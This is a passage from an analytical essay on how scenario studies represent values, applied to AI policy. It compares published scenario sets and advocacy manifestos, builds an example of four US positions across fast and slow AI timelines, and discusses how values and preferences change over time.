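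She observes that people easily agree on principles such as privacy and fairness but disagree when they have to apply them. Her example is the app that the Dutch health ministry was planning in April 2020 to warn people who had been near someone with the coronavirus. Everybody wanted it to be accurate. But an app that warns people after the briefest contact will miss few infections and keep many healthy people at home, while one that warns them only after longer contact will miss more infections and keep fewer healthy people at home. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, but they can't calculate how many needless quarantines are acceptable to avoid missing one infection.

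Principles can also conflict, as transparency does with privacy, and people may rank them differently for medical records than for a list of films they have watched. An ordered set of preferences for "AI" in general may therefore be too coarse, just as the six visions of Dutch society were too broad for the liberals and socialists they described.

The OECD (2024) has tried a version of this too. Its expert group on AI futures described desirable and undesirable futures to guide its work, and explored scenarios that might lead towards or away from them. The scenarios in Hobbs et al. (2026) vary the pace of AI instead.

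Put side by side, the sets look like this:

| Set | Horizon | What varies | What stays the same | Whose idea of a good outcome | Is it stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Up to 2032 | Pace of progress, number of leading developers | What people want, except in reaction to events | The team's, with special concern for the EU | Partly, in its conclusions |
| Gomes and colleagues | 3 to 5 years | Access to AI, how widely people use it | Six security interests | The Dutch government's | Yes |
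| *AI 2027* | About 2030 | One decision in late 2027 | The story up to that decision | Anyone's who wants humanity to survive | No, the authors offer a prediction |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | Pace of progress | The indicators that measure it | Nobody's in particular | No |
| GO-Science | 2030 | Pace of progress and its effects | AI has a profound impact | Left to the departments | No |
| STT | – | Which principle comes first | The principles | Left to public debate | Yes, as an open question |

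### Visions that organisations promote

People who campaign about AI are less shy about their values. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos, one from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI could wipe out humanity. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm that AI does now, especially to marginalised groups. The researchers asked the same questions of each text, including what a good future looks like and who can bring it about:

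| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters most | Survival | Growth and abundance | Justice and equity |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | The communities affected |
| What happens otherwise | AI disempowers or kills people | Stagnation | AI deepens existing inequality |

Each column pairs a normative position (top row) with an empirical assumption (bottom row), as the perspectives in the WRR's energy scenarios do. Someone could share DAIR's concern for justice and also believe MIRI's prediction, but none of the three texts combines these views.

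Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy on offer. They call this deterministic and think it narrows the choices that governments consider. They are probably right about the narrowing, but "deterministic" is a bit unfair, since almost any warning has the form "this will happen unless you do that", including a doctor's warning to a patient who smokes. It matters more whether the prediction is true and whether other remedies would also work.

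They prefer a pragmatic approach that judges policies by observable results, but officials would still have to decide which results to observe. Andreessen would look at growth and DAIR at who gets hurt, and both could claim to be pragmatic. The study also uses only one text per camp, which shows that the positions differ but not what most members of each camp believe.

### Asking people about a future somebody else wrote

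Computer scientists often use scenarios to find out what people value. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 studies from a large digital library, published between 2015 and early 2025, that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI. The most common purpose, in 22 of the 59, was to learn the needs and values of the people a technology would affect. Another 12 aimed to help marginalised groups imagine their own futures, 10 to provoke ethical reflection, 10 to identify threats, and 5 to explore how people saw new products.

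The reviewers also graded how much say the participants had:

| Level | What participants could do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| None | The researchers wrote and judged the scenarios themselves | 3 |
| Consult | Rank or comment on the scenarios | 21 |
| Include | Change scenarios that began with the researchers | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help create them, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
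| Own | Design everything and decide the outcome | 5 |

Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 studies at the "consult" level. Barnett and colleagues note that studies of people's values tended to be at this level. Participants therefore often gave their opinion of a future after experts had already decided which questions were worth asking. A researcher who asks older people how a voice assistant should give medical advice can learn whether they want it to be frank or gentle, but may not learn that they would rather see a nurse.

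The five studies at the "own" level came closer to letting people choose the subject. In one, researchers walked with ovaHimba villagers through their communities in Namibia and Angola while the villagers discussed which technologies they would want there. This method works for a village and its energy supply, but it would be much harder to use for the future of AI in a whole country, because participants would have to imagine systems that nobody has built yet.

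The review covers only computing research, so it says little about how governments use scenarios. The British government commissioned a study of how the public saw its earlier scenarios, but as in the "consult" studies, people were responding to scenarios that had already been written.

### Do people just let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, mainly one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and another by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. In his view, these scenarios extend technical and economic trends while "taking for granted current societal mentalities and inclinations". They include feedback that makes the danger grow, such as distrust that weakens institutions, but none that would slow it down.

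Jedlička thinks people will interpret what is happening to them, form groups and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly for rules on AI. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or their independence to it. Such a conflict could begin before AI is very powerful, simply because people expect it to become so. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity".

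The history supports Jedlička only in part. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so their example shows that people resist, but not that resistance changes the outcome. The machine-breakers were also probably defending things they already cared about, such as wages and skilled work. If so, new circumstances changed their behaviour but not their values. Jedlička doesn't separate the assumption that people will remain passive from the assumption that they will go on wanting what they want now, though a scenario writer could make either one without the other.

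The charge also fits Kulveit and colleagues badly. They describe AI transforming culture, as he acknowledges, and attitudes would change with it. They also expect a state with AI-assisted security forces to be able to suppress a revolt, and on this point he disagrees with them about the facts.

His criticism applies better to the Centre for Future Generations. Two of the 25 developments it first considered were about attitudes. In one, more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress completely. In the other, at least half of Americans believe that AI systems are conscious. The team did not include either in the final nine, arguing that they matter mainly through their effect on other things, such as an international agreement. This kept the work manageable, since a tenth development would have doubled the number of combinations to 1,024.

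The drawback is that public opinion appears in the stories mostly as a reaction. In the ending "Decentralised mayhem", crowds protest in major capitals after hackers misuse an open model, but by then nobody can take the model back. The team warns in its conclusions that many people underestimate how much society may resist. Jedlička admits that he offers no procedure for building resistance into a scenario, so it isn't obvious what the team should have done instead.

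### When one goal is enough

The makers of these sets have good reason to use a single standard. An engineer can test whether a flood wall will hold without ranking housing against birds. Similarly, an intelligence service can use one list of national interests to study how AI might endanger the country. It would be strange, and rather worrying, if the service drew up rival visions of Dutch society and chose one. Gomes and colleagues took their standard from the government and said so, which is about all readers can expect of such a study.

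The short horizon is another reason to vary the technology first. Most of these scenarios end between 2029 and 2032. AI may change a great deal by then, whereas deep convictions usually take longer to change.

But one goal is enough only for people who share it. In "Decentralised mayhem", the United States, the EU and China all ban publishing the weights of large models, but by then hackers are already using an altered open model against shops, transport companies and local governments. An official responsible for cybersecurity would conclude that the ban should have come sooner. In "Big AI", a scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, the United States moves towards restricting open models in 2027, and a few companies then take over the market. A competition official will want to reject the ban for that reason. The two officials can agree on every fact in both scenarios and still reach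 opposite conclusions about the policy.

This matters more when a whole government uses the same set of scenarios, as GO-Science intends. Sharing them can keep departments from arguing about how fast AI will improve. But if each department judges its policies by its own unstated goals, ministers may mistake a conflict between security and competition for a technical disagreement.

Five years is also long enough for preferences to change, even if values don't. Dutch resistance to the WRR's 1980 growth scenario faded within a few years. An AI law that parliament tests against scenarios for 2030 may well stay in force for decades after that.

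## What would the method look like if it were applied to AI?

An AI study in the Dutch manner would start with what different people want, then work out what each would get if AI developed quickly and if it developed slowly. The small example below is the author's own, and no institution has published it. Someone else could reasonably choose other positions, rank the goals differently or imagine other futures. The example is set in the United States, where all four positions have prominent supporters, and ends in 2050.

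### Two assumptions about speed

The fast assumption comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

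The slow assumption comes from a survey of AI experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts) in 2047.

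Multiplying the 80% by a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives about 40%. This is a rough estimate because both numbers are medians of many people's answers, but it suggests that the typical expert doubts AGI will exist by 2050. The AI Futures Project's definition requires more skill than the panel's, while the panel's adds a limit on cost. These differences might explain a few years of the gap between the two dates, but probably not a gap of more than twenty years.

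Both dates are uncertain. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely on benchmarks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling only much shorter tasks in real work. The panel, however, may have been too cautious. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already reported 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

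The fast date also changes a lot, whereas the WRR's soil map didn't change like that while its researchers were working. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had just moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and three months later he expected one in 2027.

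A further complication is that the AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and supporters of two of the four positions below want to make sure that it doesn't. The example therefore makes an assumption about what is feasible. In the fast world, AI could outperform experts at virtually all cognitive work around 2028 if nobody slowed it down. In the slow world, it could do so around 2050. Supporters of each position can then try to delay that date. (The panel's 2050 presumably allows for some regulation already, which the example ignores.)

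### Four positions that people hold

Supporters of speed think that every year of delay harms people, because stronger AI will bring cures, higher incomes and a more powerful country. They also think that if American companies hold back, foreign rivals will build it anyway and set the terms. They would rather let people try things and deal with harms as they appear. Andreessen's manifesto covers the economic half of this view. The Trump administration has emphasised AI development and American competitiveness, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants to slow down, but he gives one of the best arguments for hurrying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

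Supporters of a deliberate pace want the same benefits but think companies are improving AI faster than anyone can learn to control it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the whole field's pace deliberately (Fortune, 2026), and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The programmer Simon Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

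The letter calls for the means to slow down, while Amodei, in his September essay, asks companies to slow down. He wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He believes that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By late November he was also proposing legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

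People who put work and fair shares first ask who will own what AI produces. If a few companies replace workers with AI and keep the profits, the country can grow richer while most of its people lose income and influence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders warned in a speech about threats to jobs and the power that AI gives a handful of companies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results showing that the American public supports retraining, a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Among economists, 72% support retraining, 37% a basic income and only 14% a job guarantee.

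Supporters of a halt think nobody should build an AI too powerful for people to control, however careful the builder is. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to prohibit any AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. They would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The bill is still in committee. Because the ban includes AI that only matches people, it would almost certainly cover AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it.

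Sanders holds two of these positions at once. They are ideal types, like the WRR's perspectives, and plenty of real people will combine them.

### Six goals in four orders

The rankings below are the author's reading of what each group emphasises, with 1 as the highest priority:

| Goal | Possible measure | Speed | Pace | Fair shares | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Yearly growth of the economy | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
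| National lead | Months by which American AI is ahead | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Safety | Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Human control | Whether people could still reverse the main changes | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Work | Share of adults in work or looking for it | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Equality | Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The safety measure follows the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey about catastrophes of that size. The human control measure draws on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which calls a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. The paper gives the example of electricity, which a society probably couldn't give up now without a catastrophic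 loss of life. The measure is imperfect because supporters of all four positions are happy to keep electricity, whereas people worry that AI will bring changes they would want to undo but couldn't.

### Eight futures

Each cell describes the United States in 2050 if supporters of one position have made policy since 2027:

| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The economy has grown quickly and cures came early. A few companies own most of the new wealth. Nobody had long to check the first superhuman systems, so everything has depended on whether they were safe. | Growth is a little above its old trend. Harms appeared one at a time, and laws followed. Companies are about to build human-level AI with few general rules in place. |
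| Pace | Superhuman AI arrived around 2030, after evaluators had tested it. Most of the growth came anyway. China either slowed down too or took the lead. | Evaluators have rarely had to stop anything. Researchers have had over twenty years to study safety, and the waiting periods cost little. |
| Fair shares | Many office jobs disappeared within a few years. Taxes on the new wealth pay everyone an income. People are comfortable, but far fewer of them work, and the danger was as great as under speed. | Work has changed over a generation. Most people who lost a job retrained for another, and taxes have kept wealth from concentrating further. |
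| Halt | Every capable country has had to enforce a ban for over twenty years. If the ban has held, people are in charge and most have jobs, but they lack treatments that stronger AI might have found. | For most of the period the ban forbade something that nobody could build. People mainly noticed the limits on weaker AI. The ban is only now becoming important. |

Karger and colleagues asked economists what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast economic growth of 3.5% a year. They expected the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with only about half of that fall due to AI, and the richest tenth to hold 80% of all wealth by then. These changes are large but have historical parallels. The fast column above is more dramatic, so a reader who trusts the economists would have reason to tone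 it down.

In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones. In the cell for a deliberate pace in the fast world, the United States would therefore lose its lead if it delayed by one or two years on its own and China continued at the same rate. To address this, Amodei proposes that governments seek coordination with China and keep their export controls. Whether that would work is an empirical question that the table doesn't answer.

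### Shared needs and two kinds of disagreement

All four groups need to know what the newest AI can do and whether it behaves as its makers intend. Supporters of a deliberate pace want evaluators inside the companies, and Sanders and Casar want a federal agency to monitor AI systems at every stage. Someone who wants to protect workers needs to know which tasks AI will soon take over. Supporters of speed have the least use for evaluators, yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps. Monitoring is therefore a little like the dredging in the harbour town, which people wanted for different reasons.

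Part of this agreement comes from how the example is built. In both worlds AI catches up with experts by about 2050, so monitoring always proves worthwhile eventually. The median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel won't recognise AGI even by 2100, and the example has no column for that outcome.

Some of the disagreements are about values. In the fast world, supporters of fair shares could achieve their second goal, equality, but largely fail at their first, protecting work. Someone who cares about jobs because they pay the rent could live with this outcome, but someone who thinks people need work in order to be respected might call it a defeat. Because these two people could agree on every figure for employment and income and still disagree about the outcome, the position should probably be split in two.

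Supporters of a deliberate pace and supporters of a halt mostly disagree about facts, since both rank safety first and human control second in the table. Amodei writes that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he adds, "we would stop". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that companies can build AI safely without arguing for it. Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei has no choice but to assert this, because only that belief can justify Anthropic's strategy.

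Mowshowitz is probably right that the strategy depends on the belief, though this doesn't make the belief false. This dependence means that evidence about how well safety methods work could move people from one position to the other, while evidence about how soon AI will arrive would leave most of their disagreement unresolved. The example varies only the arrival date. It would be worth also varying whether careful companies can make superhuman AI safe, even though this would double the number of futures from eight to sixteen.

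### When a policy meets the wrong world

In the harbour town, it was important to know what each flood wall would cost if its builders were wrong about the sea. The same check is possible for AI, but only qualitatively.

Suppose the government expects the slow world and relies on retraining. A three-year course that begins in 2027 ends in 2030, and in the fast world AI could by then do the office jobs that the students trained for. The students would need an income, and the government would have to set up the payments in a hurry. The opposite mistake is less serious, because a government that prepared a basic income for 2028 could leave the plan unused if the slow world came about.

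Supporters of speed who expect the slow world intend to write laws as harms appear. If the fast world arrives instead, they may have only months between the first serious harm and AI that nobody can stop. Supporters of a halt who expect the fast world lose much less if they are wrong, because their ban mostly forbids what nobody can build anyway. The pause on weaker AI would still sacrifice some benefits, including any medical research that depended on it. The government might also lose credibility after twenty years of guarding against a danger that hadn't come.

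The conclusion that caution wins, as the egalitarians' wall seemed to, depends on believing that fast AI is dangerous. A supporter of speed who thinks fast AI is safe believes that, in the fast world, the same ban would mean twenty years of preventable deaths.

Lifland and colleagues show how a policy can depend on when advanced AI is expected to arrive. They write that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow down. Their argument combines a forecast with a judgment about acceptable risk, and someone who shares the judgment but expects AGI in 2050 has no reason to hurry. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even odds. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer.

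A rule with a measured trigger would pass both of his tests. For instance, companies might have to meet a stricter safety standard once tests show that their AI can do most of the work of building its successor. The rule would apply within a year or two in the fast world and much later in the slow one, and nobody would have to amend it whenever forecasts changed. Amodei's proposal that companies meet safety thresholds before advancing further has this form. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, and supporters of the four positions would choose very different ones.

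### Why AI is harder than farmland

In the land-use study, photosynthesis limited every plan. AI has no comparable known limit. Chips and electricity are limited, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so nobody can work out from the supply of chips what AI could do in 2050. Estimates of its economic effects are correspondingly far apart. Karger and colleagues cite one calculation in which AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a model in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute. AI is a clear example of the WRR's warning that researchers couldn't define technical limits in many other policy fields.

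In the invented wheat region, anyone could show by arithmetic that some demands couldn't be met together. Without a ceiling, the writer of an AI scenario can give her favourite position high growth, full employment and perfect safety, and no calculation can show that these are incompatible. Others can only offer the opinion that the combination sounds unlikely.

Human control is also much harder to measure than nitrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would make people better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. An improvement was expected by 58% of experts but only 37% of the public, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse. Even a perfect measure of good decisions would miss part of what people mean by autonomy, because a patient who always follows an AI's advice may make better choices about her treatment but hardly make any of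 them herself.

Growth and employment have official statistics, so a modeller would be tempted to keep them and drop human control, much as the land-use researchers dropped landscape and recreation. In this example, dropping human control would remove the second-highest goal of both the people who want a deliberate pace and those who want a halt.

The WRR's own report on AI raises a more basic objection. It compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, whose effects on society nobody could have listed beforehand. The WRR considers it impractical to list every public value and analyse AI against each, because nobody can predict which ones AI will affect, or how. It organises its advice around five tasks instead, such as regulating the technology and involving more of society in its use. Europeans had argued about farm jobs and surpluses for years before 1992, so the WRR knew which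 goals were in dispute, whereas six goals for AI in 2050 are much more of a guess. The same report calls the expectation of mass redundancy unfounded, but the WRR wrote it while the European AI Act was still a draft, and both columns of the example assume much stronger AI than it had in mind.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they hold different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Columns for large and small economic effects might therefore have separated the futures better than columns for 2028 and 2050.

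### What researchers can do without a model

Researchers can still ask people separately what they want and what they expect. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi held with 29 European experts in 2024. This version of the Delphi method brings out disagreements instead of seeking a consensus. The experts rated statements about AI policy on a five-point scale, once for how desirable they were and once for how probable. One statement was that the EU would set up citizen panels or similar ways for people to take part in governing AI. The experts thought greater participation by citizens desirable but not very probable. If the researchers had asked only whether the experts supported such panels, someone who wanted them but doubted they would happen might have looked like an opponent.

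Karger and colleagues similarly asked respondents what each of six policies would do to growth and employment and then, separately, whether they supported it. An economist may reject a job guarantee because she thinks it would fail or because she wouldn't want it even if it worked. Her two answers help to show which reason applies.

Both surveys have limits. Only two people from industry answered the first round of the European study and one the second, so it probably included few supporters of speed. Ojanen and colleagues also stopped asking for rankings after the first round, because respondents found some of them difficult and considered many options equally important. Most people's preferences are likely to be less tidy than the example's rankings from 1 to 6.

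Researchers can also cross the positions with the assumptions, and look for steps that several groups would accept, without a model. A reader who disagrees with one cell can rewrite it and leave the other seven alone. But the table can't quantify the trade-offs between scenarios, as the WRR could for farming. Nobody can yet calculate how many lives would be lost by delaying AI for a year, or how much the delay would improve safety, and supporters of speed and of a deliberate pace would need both numbers to settle their argument.

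## Can a fixed set of scenarios represent preferences that change?

In the AI example, supporters of each position rank six goals in 2027 and keep that order until 2050. The WRR's farming study and the Nature Outlook also used a fixed set, meaning a small number of scenarios whose normative positions the researchers choose at the start and don't change during the study. But someone who puts growth first at thirty may put safety first at fifty, and her children may care about something that isn't on the list.

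Preferences can change even when values do not. A value is a lasting conviction about what is good or important, such as privacy or fairness, while a preference is a ranking of options that may change with circumstances. For example, a commuter who values clean air may prefer to cycle in June and drive in January.

### Five kinds of value change

Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, proposed a typology for engineers, who often design things that people will still be using decades later. De Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin (2021), in *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies*, give a historical example of each kind:

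| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value appears | Sustainability became a shared concern in the late twentieth century |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | After boilers exploded on early steamboats, safety became a main concern of their designers |
| The relative importance of values changes | Car designers first protected mainly the people inside, and later paid more attention to pedestrians |
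| People understand a value differently | Privacy can mean being left alone, but it increasingly means control over personal data |
| People translate a value into different requirements | A safe refrigerator was once one whose coolant couldn't burn, and later one with a low risk of explosion |

Refrigerator coolants show how requirements for safety can change while safety itself remains the value behind them. Manufacturers had chosen coolants called CFCs because they don't burn. When CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer and governments banned them, engineers took a new interest in flammable coolants. They could call these safe partly because a modern refrigerator contains far less coolant than one from the 1930s.

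It isn't always clear which kind of change has taken place. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, use the car to illustrate a change in priority, but add that the change could also count as a new specification of safety. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, face the same difficulty with the European "right to be forgotten" of 2014, which lets people demand the removal of old material about themselves from the internet. The right may express a new value, or an old value in a new setting, since a British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind them.

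Scenario builders also have to consider that more people may come to hold a value, and that the same person may want different things in different situations. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) includes the first of these among the ways a society's values can change.

### How fast do values move?

If values take fifty years to change, the change matters less to a study that looks five years ahead. Evidence on how fast values change comes mainly from old texts and from repeated surveys of the same people.

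De Wildt and colleagues analyzed the texts with a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents. Searching for the name of a value could miss relevant articles, because an engineer can write about combining the readings of many electricity meters, which protects privacy, without mentioning privacy. The researchers gave the program a few "anchor words" for each value, checked the group of words it produced, and calculated the share of each year's articles that dealt with that topic.

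The idea of sustainability appeared in scientific articles on energy policy in the 1970s, although authors only began to use the word in the late 1980s. More than 40% of the articles now deal with it. For most energy technologies, authors wrote about efficiency and cost before safety and security, and justice hardly appeared before the 2010s. In articles on nuclear energy, economic viability was the leading value until safety overtook it in the late 1980s.

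These results show what scientists wrote about, which is only indirect evidence of what people valued. As de Wildt and colleagues acknowledge, a growing number of articles on reactor safety may mean that safety has become more important, or that engineers have found more ways to improve it. The early date for sustainability is also uncertain, because "renewable" was one of the words used to identify it, and someone who recommended renewable energy in 1975 may have been worried about imported oil.

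Surveys suggest that attitudes change more slowly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compared two accounts of how adults' attitudes develop. In the first, people revise their views when they learn something new. In the second, they settle on a view early in life, and their answers vary a little around it.

Three interviews with the same person can help to distinguish a lasting change of mind from a passing mood. Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy as 2 out of 5 in the first interview and 4 in the second. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should be near 4. If she was in a different mood, her first answer should predict the third as well as her second does. Kiley and Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from an American survey of 2006 to 2014. The pattern was complex but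 fitted settled views "somewhat" better than lasting change.

A few years may be too short to notice slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six studies that followed people for much longer and found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout their lives. But these changes were small compared with the differences between people, and answers also fluctuated considerably from year to year. These findings qualify the picture of settled adults but do not overturn it.

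A society's values can change faster than those of its members, because new people replace old ones. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so a society's values change as one generation succeeds another. On this account, sustainability could have grown in the energy literature even if adults' values stayed the same, since few people who wrote about energy in 1970 were still writing in 2020. In the AI example, every American adult under 42 in 2050 will have been a child or not yet born in 2026.

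Some values also change within generations. Leijen, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, found that safety had become more important to all generations, while conformity and the wish to achieve had hardly changed. Public values can also shift without any change in private ones. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes groups whose members all follow a norm they privately dislike, because each believes the others approve of it. Van de Poel thinks the same can happen with values. If so, a position that seems to have no supporters could gain many once people start talking to each other.

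So most changes in adults' convictions probably won't make the positions in a five-year study outdated, though a shock such as a war or a pandemic could. Researchers can't assume the same for a study that looks 25 years ahead.

### More people adopt an existing position

In the harbour town, 380 of 1,000 residents put jobs first. Perhaps only 250 will in 2045, because younger residents care more about nature. The three scenarios remain just as useful, since the researchers never claimed that most people wanted any of them. A fixed set therefore still works after this change, because the options stay the same and only the result of a vote between them would differ.

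The fixed set of scenarios still works as a list of positions, but it doesn't cover everything that could happen. In each of the eight cells of the AI table, one group makes policy from 2027 until 2050, so none describes a future in which power changes hands. For example, supporters of speed might govern until 2032 and then lose to supporters of a halt. In the fast world, the ban would then come roughly four years after AI could have overtaken human experts.

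A position can also lose nearly all its supporters. Hopster's *Future value change* gives the example of chastity, which has lost much of its moral importance in the West since the 1960s. A set of scenarios from 1955 might have included one built around chastity. That scenario would still be coherent today, but it would take the place of one that more people want.

### The same goals get different weights

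Suppose the harbour council scores three plans for the shipyard from 0 to 10 on jobs and on nature. The scores here are invented. Keeping the shipyard scores 10 on jobs and 0 on nature, closing it scores 0 on jobs and 10 on nature, and moving it to a smaller, cleaner dock scores 7 on both.

A resident gives jobs a weight *w* and nature the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. For her, keeping the shipyard is worth 10*w*, closing it is worth 10(1 − *w*), and moving it is worth 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*), which is always 7. She prefers to keep the shipyard as long as 10*w* is greater than 7:

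| Weight on jobs | Keep (10, 0) | Move (7, 7) | Close (0, 10) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 7 | 1 | Keep |
| 0.8 | 8 | 7 | 2 | Keep |
| 0.7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | Keep or move |
| 0.6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | Move |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | Move |

Someone who cares equally about jobs and nature chooses (7, 7), which is better on both goals than (5, 5), the average of the two extreme scenarios. Averaging the extremes therefore doesn't show what someone with intermediate preferences would choose. If the researchers had published only the two extreme scenarios, a reader might have guessed that this person wanted something halfway between them.

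The extremes don't even show whether a good compromise exists. If the move had scored only (4, 4), nobody would choose it at any weight, because the better of the two extremes always scores at least 5. Residents would then switch straight from keeping the shipyard to closing it when the weight on jobs fell below 0.5.

The table also shows how a gradual change in values can produce an abrupt change of choice. If the resident's weight on jobs starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.01 a year, then for twenty years she wants to keep the shipyard, and within about another year she wants to move it. She ranks jobs above nature throughout, so a study that describes positions only by the order of their goals, as the AI example does, would assign her to the same position before and after the switch.

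How abrupt the change is depends partly on how the researchers express values. In the wheat region from the land-use study's illustration, the conservationist set a limit on farmland. If she gradually lowers it from 20 hectares to 10, irrigated wheat gradually replaces rain-fed wheat. If she instead puts a price on each hectare left to nature, the best plan is 20 rain-fed hectares below 400 ECU and 10 irrigated hectares above it. A mix of the two is never the single best plan. The harbour council has less freedom than the farmers because it must keep the whole shipyard or none of it.

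Changes in weight can also reverse. According to van de Poel and Kudina, health and safety gained importance early in the COVID-19 pandemic relative to economic welfare, democracy, privacy and equality, but later lost some of it. If the shipyard's lease came up for renewal during such a period, the council might sign a forty-year lease based on priorities that lasted two years.

These movements follow some order, which helps scenario builders. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four studies that followed people over time. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to gain slightly and conflicting ones to lose. If that holds generally, researchers can concentrate on trade-offs between conflicting values, as most fixed sets already do, instead of preparing for every possible combination of weights.

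A fixed set can therefore partly handle shifting weights. In the harbour example, three scenarios cover every weight, provided the researchers look for the points where the choice changes and include the move. With eight goals and thousands of types of land, a model can search for these points. For AI in 2050, nobody has a model that could find them, and a writer with four extreme positions can only guess where the compromises are.

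### A new value appears

Suppose planners in 1960 wrote four energy scenarios, with cheap power, secure supply and mining jobs as their goals. A reader in 1990 cares about sustainability. She may notice that one scenario uses less coal, but she can't tell how sustainable it is because nobody calculated its emissions. Changing the weights on the original goals doesn't help her, since none of them measures sustainability.

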